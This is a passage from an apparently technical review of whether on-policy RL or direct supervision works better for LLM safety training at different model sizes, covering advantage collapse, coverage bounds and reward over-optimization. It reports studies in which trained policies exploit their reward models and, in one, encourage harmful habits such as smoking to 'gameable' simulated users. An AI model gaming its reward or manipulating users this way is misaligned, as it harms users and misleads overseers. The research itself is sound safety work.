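Haldar and colleagues report a single figure for each method at each size, with no random seeds, repeated runs or error bars. For the smaller model, adding the same kind of on-policy term lowered the SALAD attack rate by 16 points with the Hellinger loss and raised it by 16 points with the JS loss. One would expect the two losses to behave alike, because both treat good and bad answers symmetrically. With the paper's choice of $g$, the JS loss is ordinary logistic classification of answers as good or bad, and the Hellinger loss replaces the logistic curve with an exponential one. Either the small model is very sensitive to the exact shape of the loss, or results at this size vary a lot from run to run. Either way, an average difference of one or two points in the total is weak evidence.

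The six divergences partly substitute for repeated runs. Five of the six totals moved in the hybrid's favour between the smaller model and the larger. If each total were equally likely to move either way, five or more would move in the hybrid's favour about 11% of the time. The six pairs also share their starting models, data and reward model, so a quirk in any of these could move several totals in the same direction.

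The result could also depend on the training settings. The paper lists one learning rate for safety training, $5\times10^{-5}$, and one value of $\beta$, with no sign that either was adjusted for model size. Piskorz and colleagues found that the learning rate could matter more than who wrote the training answers. The best rate may also differ between the hybrid and direct supervision, and may change as the model grows. The only intermediate value of $\lambda$ is 0.5. If a small model benefits from some exploration but suffers from too much, it could do worse than direct supervision at 0.5 and better at 0.8. Testing 0.8 at both sizes, with a few seeds each, would show whether the smaller model needs to avoid on-policy training or just needs less of it.

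## Exploration needs a model that sometimes answers safely

The best theoretical reason to expect larger models to gain more from exploration concerns what they are likely to sample:

1. Training on a model's own scored answers can reinforce only answers that the model actually writes.
2. A larger model writes good answers more often.
3. So a larger model has more good behaviour to reinforce, and gains more.

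*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mostly makes successful behaviour more frequent, and that this behaviour was already latent in the starting model. The evidence comes from giving both models repeated attempts at the same problems. The trained model solves more problems when attempts are few, but the starting model often catches up when there are many. If this carries over to safety, a model that never refuses a request for credit card numbers can't learn to refuse by exploring.

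The argument is sound when it is about how often a model already answers safely. But parameter count is a poor predictor of that rate, and a model that nearly always answers safely has little to gain from exploration.

### When a group of answers carries a signal

If the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, a GRPO group teaches the model something only when it contains both kinds. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer to a particular prompt is safe. Then $G$ independent answers are all safe with probability $p^G$ and all unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

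$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

for a mixed group. Chen and colleagues base their analysis in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* on this formula. For groups of eight it gives:

| Chance that one answer is safe | All eight unsafe | Mixed | All eight safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 57% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99% | 0.4% |
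| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 8% | 92% |

In GRPO, every advantage is zero when the responses in a group are all safe or all unsafe, so neither kind of group provides a training signal. Researchers call this "advantage collapse."

When $p$ is small, $P_{\text{mix}}$ is close to $Gp$, so doubling the group size helps about as much as doubling the model's chance of a safe answer. At $p=0.01$, the groups of four that Haldar and colleagues used would be mixed 4% of the time, and the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* 47% of the time. Extra sampling can therefore give a small model some of the benefit that a larger model might bring. Returning to the same prompt also helps. With $p=0.01$ and groups of eight, the chance of never having seen a safe answer drops below 1% after 58 visits. In *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) derive a bound with the same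 exponential form for iterative training. They also report that their experiments qualitatively confirm the prediction that GRPO fails at low $p$.

The formula is symmetrical in $p$ and $1-p$, which complicates the claim that larger models gain more. A model that improves from $p=0.1$ to $p=0.5$ gets more signal, but one that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 loses most of it, as its share of mixed groups falls from 57% to 8%. The loss does no harm on a prompt that the model already handles well, but it means that greater ability can leave less to gain from exploration.

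The share of mixed groups also depends on how $p$ varies across prompts. Suppose a model has $p=0.01$ on half its prompts and $p=0.99$ on the other half. It answers safely half the time overall, but only 8% of its groups are mixed, compared with 99% for a model with $p=0.5$ on every prompt. Because $P_{\text{mix}}$ is concave in $p$, a model's average safety rate gives only an upper bound on its share of mixed groups, and the share reaches that bound only if every prompt has the same $p$.

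A learned reward model gives graded scores, so exact ties are rare. A group of entirely unsafe answers therefore still has non-zero advantages, but GRPO reinforces the unsafe answers that scored highest. Those answers might be less compliant and so closer to a refusal, or they might just be better written.

### Changing the starting probability without changing the size

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of coverage separately from that of model size, using the simple task of writing one particular film quotation. They fine-tuned some copies of each model to produce the quotation more often and others to avoid it. Then they trained every copy with a reward for only the exact quotation and a penalty for length. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after that training.

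| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned towards it, before | Fine-tuned towards it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest unmodified model learned nothing, while the smallest reached 92.5% after supervised training raised its starting probability to 8%. Copies that had learned to avoid the quotation stayed at zero at every size. So exploration worked only when the model already gave the desired answer some of the time, and a little direct supervision could get it to that point. Size may still have had an indirect effect, since the fine-tuning raised the starting probability much more in the larger models.

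Starting probability doesn't fully determine the final success rate, though. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with a 3.9% success rate, about the same as Qwen2-7B on the quotation task, but reached only 10%. It reached 92% when Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for correct intermediate steps. On the quotation task, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10% when the reward was based on how many edits separated an answer from the target.

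A model can therefore learn an answer it almost never writes if the reward rises as its answers get closer to that one. A safety reward model might do this by scoring partial compliance above full compliance, and refusal above both. But Clay and colleagues built their graded rewards around one known target, and a learned reward model is less reliable. The claim that exploration reinforces only what a model already does is most likely to hold when rewards are all-or-nothing.

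### What the theory of coverage proves

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a general result about the role of the starting model. They measure coverage with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty. If $\pi^\star$ gives a certain refusal 90% of the time and the starting model gives it 0.1% of the time, the ratio for that answer is 900. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers, so a high value means poor coverage.

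Their theorem concerns algorithms that can discover answers only by sampling them. Roughly, any such algorithm has to draw at least

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

answers, unless it obtains reward scores for a large fraction of all possible answers. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The second term appears because the penalty limits how far $\pi^\star$ can move from the starting model.

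In the proof, a single hidden answer earns a high reward, and the starting model rarely writes it. An algorithm can try policies until one happens to favour that answer, which takes exponentially long in the number of features the policy uses. Or it can sample from the starting model about $C_{\text{cov}}$ times until the answer turns up, which is also slow when coverage is poor.

Poor coverage means that more answers must be sampled, but it need not increase the number of reward scores. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from Foster and colleagues, draws many answers and at first requests scores only for pairs that differ enough from those already scored. The number of scores it needs doesn't grow with $C_{\text{cov}}$. Ordinary online DPO doesn't select pairs this way, and can need about $C_{\text{cov}}$ scores as well as many samples. The difference matters if people do the scoring, because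 a developer can then use more computing time to reduce human labour.

These bounds don't include parameter count. A larger model needs fewer samples only if it has better coverage of the answers that the task calls for. The bounds do include the number of features, $d$, which is usually higher in larger models. The guarantee for SpannerSampling allows the number of reward scores to grow with $d^2$, but this is an upper limit, so it doesn't show whether larger models need more scores or fewer. The theory also treats the policy as a linear function of fixed features, which corresponds to a language model with every layer frozen except the last, so it doesn't cover how adding parameters changes what the other layers learn.

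Chen and colleagues argue in *The Coverage Principle* that next-token prediction implicitly favours models with good coverage of their training text. This is one reason to expect better coverage from better pretraining, but if the text seldom follows a harmful request with a refusal, a model can get better at predicting it without refusing more often.

### Larger models often start safer

Within the Qwen3 family, the average safety error before further safety training falls as model size increases, as expected. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 48.2% at 0.6 billion parameters, 35.3% at 1.7 billion and 22.6% at 4 billion. *Rethinking GRPO* reports 19.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

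Other families don't follow this pattern. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 7 and 8 billion parameters start at 43.7% and 39.1%, both worse than Qwen3-1.7B. They learned to reason from a larger model's answers, and this training evidently matters more here than their size.

A lower starting rate of harmful answers also doesn't guarantee more training signal. The next table shows the maximum share of eight-answer groups that would contain both safe and unsafe answers, calculated from the starting rates on two benchmarks. It assumes training on similar prompts with a safe-or-unsafe reward.

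| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Most groups that could be mixed | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Most groups that could be mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.4% | 95% | 66.5% | 96% |
| 1.7B | 52.7% | 99% | 36.1% | 97% |
| 4B | 38.2% | 98% | 8.3% | 50% |
| 8B | 35.1% | 97% | 4.5% | 31% |

On StrongREJECT, the ceiling drops by two thirds between the smallest and the largest model because the larger models already refuse most of these prompts, while on HarmBench it hardly changes. A fixed set of training prompts can therefore favour smaller or larger models, depending on how hard the prompts are. A fairer comparison would train each model on prompts that it answers safely about half the time.

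In mathematics, larger models seem to get more signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports how often all eight answers in a group received the same reward. This happened in 45% of groups for a Qwen2.5 base model with 0.5 billion parameters, 37% at 3 billion and 28% at 14 billion. However, a 7-billion-parameter model did better than the 14-billion one in the paper's comparison of sizes.

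They trained on problems of intermediate difficulty, which reduced the number that their models always solved, but both kinds of collapse still occurred. In a specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model, the answers were all wrong in 24.8% of groups and all right in 15.2%. Collapse can also get worse over time. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a mathematics run in which the share of steps with uniform groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. One would expect such a rise if the model learned to solve more of the problems on every attempt.

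### When half the groups are wholly unsafe

In safety training, the damaging kind of collapse can be common. Chen and colleagues applied plain GRPO to Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with harmful prompts and a safe-or-unsafe reward, and found that half of the eight-answer groups were entirely unsafe. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of a safe answer, $p$ would have to be about 8%, which means 92% of answers would be harmful. The highest harmful-answer rate for any of the four starting models in their main results, on any benchmark, is 64%. The training prompts may have been harder than the benchmarks, but more likely the models were consistently unsafe on some prompts and fairly safe on others, in which case averaging over prompts would hide the problem.

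Chen and colleagues also found what they call unsafe diversification. On difficult prompts, harmful answers stayed frequent and became more varied in meaning as training went on. They blame the entropy bonus, a term in their version of GRPO that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. When the advantages vanish, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. Over a set of equally rewarded unsafe answers, the best policy is then

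$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the weights of the penalty and the bonus. Both were 1 in their training, so $\alpha$ was one half. Two unsafe answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% would move to 67% and 33%. The model would give a wider range of harmful answers without becoming any safer.

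This result assumes that the set contains no safe answer. If it contained one unsafe answer with a probability of 99% and one safe answer with 1%, the same formula would raise the safe answer's probability to 9%, and later groups would be much more likely to include it. So an entropy bonus can also help exploration, and the theorem alone doesn't determine which effect will be stronger. Without the bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula predicts no diversification.

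The KL penalty has a weight of 1.0, which is 25 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. If the plain GRPO runs used the same weight, the penalty pulled them strongly back towards an unsafe starting model, and their results may understate what GRPO can do.

### Supplying the missing safe answers

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Beacon, adds a supervised term to GRPO on harmful prompts:

$$\mathcal{J}_h = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda_{\text{SRS}}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

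Here $y^*$ is a safe reference answer of $T$ tokens, and $\lambda_{\text{SRS}}$ is 1. Like f-HAL, this combines exploration with direct supervision, so the model receives a safe example even when it has sampled none. Beacon also makes three other changes:

- It pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and discards the quarter of the pairs with the smallest contrast.
- On harmless prompts, it scores usefulness and honesty as well as safety, which discourages needless refusals.
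- Also on harmless prompts, it adds a further KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

On Qwen3-8B, Beacon's average safety error was 1.9%, compared with 15.5% for GRPO, 17.9% for DPO and 12.5% for SFT combined with GRPO. Three GRPO variants designed by other researchers to address advantage collapse did no better than plain GRPO, with errors of 16.1% to 16.5%.

He, Sun and colleagues' method may explain why restoring the advantages isn't enough. It adds invented reward values to a uniform group before standardizing the scores. In a group where every answer is wrong, each real answer then gets the same negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from what it wrote without showing it what to write instead. The method raised accuracy in mathematics by 4 to 6 points, but a model that has many ways of complying with a harmful request may switch from one to another.

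The ablation, in which Chen and colleagues switched parts of Beacon on and off, gives a less tidy picture of the safe references:

| Version of Beacon on Qwen3-8B | Safety error (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Safe answers to harmful prompts when sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 5.16 | 10.2 | 24.3 |
| Filtering and safe references | 2.36 | 14.4 | 49.7 |
| Everything except safe references | 4.68 | 1.6 | 50.4 |
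| Everything except filtering | 5.42 | 1.4 | 50.5 |
| Full method | 1.88 | 1.2 | 50.6 |

Adding references to the filtered version doubled the share of safe answers that the model sampled, as the theory predicts. The changes for harmless prompts also doubled it, without any supplied answers. When those changes were already in place, adding references barely changed the share of safe samples but still cut the safety error from 4.68% to 1.88%. The references therefore help, but adding a safe answer to groups where every sampled answer was unsafe can't be the whole reason.

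The exact figures are hard to trust for two reasons. The error is 15.52% with plain GRPO and 5.16% with filtering alone, a surprisingly large gain from discarding a quarter of the pairs, so something else may have differed between the two runs. The 2.36% also can't be the four-benchmark average that the paper uses elsewhere, because an over-refusal rate of 14.4% alone would add 3.6 points to that average.

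Across five Qwen3 sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Beacon had the lowest error of the methods compared and reduced the starting error by 15.6 to 30.4 points. So a hybrid method can work well on models smaller than the one for which Haldar and colleagues preferred direct supervision. Since Beacon changes several things at once, its success at 0.6 billion parameters doesn't show that the on-policy part was responsible.

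### GRPO against supervised training on self-written answers

Comparing plain GRPO with a purely supervised method is a cleaner test of exploration. Chen and colleagues include such a method, ThinkSafe, which fine-tunes a model on safe answers that the model wrote before training. The table shows average safety errors and also lists over-refusal separately.

| Model | Starting error (%) | GRPO error (%) | ThinkSafe error (%) | GRPO over-refusal (%) | ThinkSafe over-refusal (%) |
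|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 24.9 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 25.6 | 1.6 |

ThinkSafe easily outperforms GRPO on both Qwen3 models, but GRPO does better on both R1-Distill models. Each family includes a model with 8 billion parameters, so parameter count alone is not enough to choose between the methods.

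GRPO's lead over ThinkSafe on R1-Distill-8B looks small only because over-refusal offsets it. Across the three harmful-answer benchmarks, GRPO averages 13% harmful answers and ThinkSafe 25%. But GRPO made the model refuse a quarter of the harmless test prompts, and many developers would reject it for that reason.

The formula for mixed groups accounts for part of this. GRPO cut the error by 19 and 23 points on the R1-Distill models, which started out unsafe on about half of the harmful prompts and so could produce many mixed groups. Qwen3 already handled most StrongREJECT prompts well, so GRPO had fewer mixed groups to use. Yet both Qwen3 models gave harmful answers to more than a third of HarmBench prompts, which left much room for improvement, and ThinkSafe did improve them. Qwen3 may already have been able to refuse such requests without doing so by default, which would help a method that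 begins by eliciting refusals from the model.

Within the Qwen3 family, most of the apparent effect of size again comes from GRPO's poor StrongREJECT result on the smaller model. GRPO's deficit shrinks from 19.9 points at 4 billion parameters to 11.0 at 8 billion, but only from 16.0 to 14.1 without that benchmark.

The two methods' results probably also come from different teams. Chen and colleagues' figures for the untrained Qwen3-4B and several supervised baselines match those in *ThinkSafe* to two decimal places, which suggests that Chen's team reused them. Lee and colleagues ran their own comparison with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, where ThinkSafe produced a safer model with comparable reasoning in about one-seventh of the time. ThinkSafe's advantage therefore extends to a smaller model in the same family, but they did not test a small model from a family that suits GRPO.

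### When the reward favours harmful advice

Poor coverage can also protect a model, because a reward that favours harmful answers can't reinforce them if the model never writes them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this case in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* by training 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO. Another language model played the users and rated how satisfied they would be with each answer. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward answers that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The others preferred sound advice. The study measured how much more a model encouraged harmful behaviour, or echoed political opinions, with gameable users than with the rest.

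The effect of size reversed between settings. In Therapy Talk, where the model acts as a therapy chatbot, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In Action Advice, where a general assistant gives advice on similar temptations, the correlation was +0.81. It was +0.72 in a setting about political questions, though leaving out one model could reduce it to 0.12.

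Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to cues in the prompts. In Therapy Talk, the model is told that a user is vulnerable, while in Action Advice it has to infer from a user's tone that the user wants approval. When the researchers gave the Action Advice model a therapist's role, the positive correlation with size disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in tone, the correlation came close to the negative one in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem better at noticing both kinds of cue. They become more careful when a prompt explicitly warns them, but they can exploit a hint that the user wants approval.

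To separate the effects of size and safety training, the researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, in Therapy Talk. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no exploitation, so size alone didn't prevent it. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that earlier safety training protected the chat models by making harmful answers too rare for GRPO to find.

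This is plausible because each run produced only 3,000 answers, half of them to gameable users. A model that encouraged harm in one of every thousand answers to these users would do so only once or twice per run. But chat models, unlike base models, have also learned to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of safety training. It also includes no small base models. Safety training may work better in larger models, so size could still matter indirectly.

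A model's first answers also don't show whether it is protected. The Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began with no measurable exploitation. The 4-billion-parameter model's exploitation stayed at that level for the first half of training, then rose sharply and finished above that of the two smallest models. The reward was graded from 1 to 10, so it may have led the model towards harmful advice in small steps, much as partial credit led Clay and colleagues' models to answers they rarely wrote.

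Eshuijs and colleagues expect training on harmful answers from another source to bypass this protection, since the model would no longer have to produce such answers itself. They trained only with GRPO, so they did not test this prediction. Testing it would require training the same 11 models on a fixed set of harmful answers and checking whether the larger chat models still resist in Therapy Talk.

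## Larger policies trained against a fixed reward model

A policy that samples many safe answers can still learn the wrong behavior if the reward model can't distinguish them from bad ones. In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar and colleagues used one DeBERTa reward model for both policy sizes, so the reward model was weaker relative to the larger policy. This could hold the larger policy back, because it may be better at finding answers that the reward model overrates, or it could matter little, because a larger policy writes better answers to begin with.

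Experiments with fixed judges do not support the general claim that larger policies gain more from on-policy training. Larger policies gained less in the two older studies of policy size, and in the closest comparison with direct supervision, the on-policy lead narrowed as the policies grew. But these results depend heavily on the judge, and a developer with the resources for a larger policy can usually use a larger judge too.

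### When measured reward rises and true reward falls

Training against a reward model usually improves a policy's answers at first. Later the policy may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, so the measured reward keeps rising while their true quality falls, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization without human raters. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the proxy reward and the "true" reward from the gold model throughout a run.

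They expressed how far a policy had moved from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. In reinforcement learning, the true reward, counted from its starting value, closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The derivative is zero at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain peaks at $\beta d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the true reward peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gain of 1.8.

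In these runs, a larger reward model left $\alpha$ nearly unchanged and lowered $\beta$. If $\beta$ fell to 0.35 in the example, the peak would move to 6.4 and the gain would rise to 2.2. With a larger reward model, the policy can therefore move further before its answers get worse, and it improves more during training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a run in which a policy with 4 billion parameters wrote short stories and a trained judge of the same size compared them. The paper gives the policy two Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses as in chess, one based on its own judge's verdicts and the other on those of a reference judge with 32 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the reference rating fell from 803 to 501. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf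 judge had reached 542 by then, so training the judge had brought no benefit at that point in the run.

### Two earlier tests of policy size

Gao and colleagues also trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, which had only 12 million parameters. They used PPO, an on-policy method older than GRPO, without a KL penalty. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less before that reward peaked. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies. The gap between measured and true reward, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the reward model, was also almost the same. The results were similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters.

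They had expected the larger policy to over-optimize faster. If their formula holds for both policies, a peak at the same distance with a smaller gain means that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are smaller by the same factor for the larger policy, so its curve is a flatter version of the smaller policy's. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy is a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from before reinforcement learning. They tested only two sizes, though, and warn that they may have missed a trend.

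Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained much larger policies, with 9 to 200 billion parameters, against fixed reward models of 32 and 200 billion. They tested the policies on mathematics (MATH), programming (LiveCodeBench) and difficult science questions (GPQA). With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from on-policy training fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Gains also shrank with the 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was at least as large as every policy, so the decline can't be explained simply by policies being larger than their reward model.

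The larger policies probably had less left to learn, and Hou and colleagues also suspect that the reward models were inaccurate. The measured reward kept rising during training, but scores on most of the reasoning tests levelled off early.

Both studies used models that are now old and, more importantly here, neither compared on-policy training with direct supervision at each size. If larger policies gain less from every kind of further training, GRPO's lead over DPO could stay the same or even grow while both methods' gains shrink.

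### A 2026 test in which the judge changed the size effect

In a much newer test, Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories per prompt and a judge picks the better one. They used two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge. The "answer-only" judge was trained with SFT to give its verdict immediately, while the "thinking" judge was trained with GRPO and wrote out its reasoning first. Both learned from the verdicts of the 32-billion-parameter reference judge.

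With the answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher reference ratings. With the thinking judge, the largest policy again reached the highest peak, but its rating declined after around step 130 of roughly 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. The next table gives the difference between the two judges at each policy's peak. A positive number means the answer-only judge produced the better policy.

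| Policy size | Answer-only minus thinking (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Both columns of runs used the same policies, algorithm and judge size. Only the judge's training and the form of its verdicts differed, and these changed how much a larger policy benefited. Which judge works better may even depend on the policy's size, although the interval for the difference at the smallest policy includes zero.

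Selecting a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set would have led to the wrong choice, because the thinking version agreed with the reference more often on existing pairs of stories at every judge size. In a separate test, training against an earlier checkpoint of a thinking judge, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than training against a later one with 82.3%. A judge has to be right about the answers the policy is currently writing, which gradually become unlike the stories the judge learned from.

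These ratings measure how good a policy became, not how much it gained, so they are compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies start higher and gain less. They also come from single runs and one reference judge, which may have blind spots. At the peak of one answer-only run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. When a different large model compared stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred the answer-only ones in 42 of 80 cases. The main runs involved only creative writing, and no policy was trained on a fixed dataset of comparisons.

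### Online and offline training at three policy sizes

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, come closest to a matched comparison. Their online and offline runs used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO. In the notation used for DPO above, it is proportional to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta \log h_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log h_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

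DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers widens, whereas IPO's is lowest at a fixed margin. The offline runs used answer pairs from an existing dataset, and the online runs used pairs generated by the current policy.

The offline and online policies drew on the same information about what counts as a good answer. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters learned from the original human comparisons, then relabelled them. The offline policies trained directly on the new labels, while the online policies trained against a 770-million-parameter proxy judge that had learned from those labels. This removes a problem in the experiment by Haldar and colleagues, whose hybrid could draw on both curated answers and a reward model trained on other data.

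Tang and colleagues also used the golden model to score the results, as a win rate against a fixed policy trained directly on the golden model's preference labels. They tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs and pooled the results, but used only one setting for the online runs. Any advantage from tuning therefore went to the offline runs.

With policies of 770 million parameters, online training reached a higher peak performance on all four tasks: summarization, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Chatbot Arena conversations and Anthropic's harmlessness data. It also generally performed better at the same KL divergence. Its lead at the peak was smaller on Chatbot Arena and on harmlessness, the task closest to safety alignment, than on the other two.

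Online training might outperform offline training only because the policy trains on more varied answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, including the judge's verdicts, and used the batches as an offline dataset. A fresh copy of the starting model trained on them in the original order ended up almost identical to the online policy, as expected. They then shuffled the batches and trained another copy on the same answers and verdicts, but now an answer from late in the online run might come at the beginning.

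On three of the four tasks, the shuffled data worked little better than the ordinary offline dataset, though on Chatbot Arena it came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So the answers need to be roughly what the policy would write at that moment, but they don't have to come from the latest version. Good answers alone weren't enough, since offline policies trained on pairs from the finished online policy improved only slightly.

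The result also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with plain SFT on the better answer of each pair, the shuffled data roughly matched online training. Fresh answers may therefore help most with losses that also lower the probability of a worse answer, since the policy learns little when that answer is one it would never write.

The next experiment used policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters but kept the 770-million-parameter judge. At each size, each method's score was its 90th-percentile result across runs divided by the online figure. The offline policies slowly narrowed the gap as size increased, but online training generally stayed ahead, although the two methods performed similarly on Chatbot Arena at 3 billion parameters. The gap between online training and the shuffled replay closed faster on two of the three tasks tested, so larger policies seem to depend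 less on seeing their data in the right order.

In this scaling test, the advantage of on-policy training shrank as the policy grew, which is the opposite of the size effect that Haldar and colleagues suggested. Direct supervision never clearly took the lead, so the result isn't a crossover. It also can't count as evidence about harmlessness, because the test covered three of the four tasks and the paper's discussion of it names only Chatbot Arena.

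Differences in training are another reason not to rely on the trend. Because computing power was limited, the team trained larger policies with smaller batches and for fewer steps. Before preference training, the smallest policy had gone through the SFT data three or four times, the middle one about once, and the largest had seen about half of it. If the larger policies had too little training, both methods would have left them near their starting point, and the ratio between the two results would have moved towards 1.

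A better starting policy also raises the ratio of offline to online win rates, even if the gap between them stays the same. Suppose offline training reaches a win rate of 20% and online training reaches 30%, a ratio of 67%. If a larger policy raises both win rates by 30 points, the ratio becomes 83%, but online training still leads by ten points.

### Direct supervision also over-optimizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO and its relatives have the same problem, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC). They tried seven penalty strengths for each combination of model size and method, and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with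 those in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted this curve well, with win rate in place of true reward. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, performed worse and began to over-optimize almost at once. The largest model over-optimized less, and with IPO its performance declined little or not at all. The smaller models also relied more on answer length, which explained more of the variation in how much training had raised or lowered an answer's probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features such as length.

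In safety training, the corresponding shortcut might be to learn that answers opening with an apology are good, whatever the prompt. A small model that learns this from a fixed dataset will refuse harmless requests, just as one trained with GRPO might. If limited capacity also makes direct supervision worse, Haldar and colleagues' explanation for the small model's reward hacking doesn't show why the *difference* between the methods should depend on size.

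In DPO, however, the policy takes the reward model's place, so the model that distinguishes good answers from bad grows with the policy, while a fixed external reward model doesn't improve. This could explain some of the narrowing that Tang and colleagues saw, because only the offline side of their scaling test got a larger model for learning the preferences.

At a single model size, the better method can depend on the data. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO beat the reference model in 84.3% of cases and GRPO in 81.6%, averaged over three seeds. When they used UltraFeedback instead, GRPO had the higher win rate on a standard instruction-following test, 74.2% against 69.1%. In the GRPO run they followed closely, measured reward and win rate rose together throughout, so on-policy training doesn't always reach the point where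 win rate falls as measured reward keeps rising.

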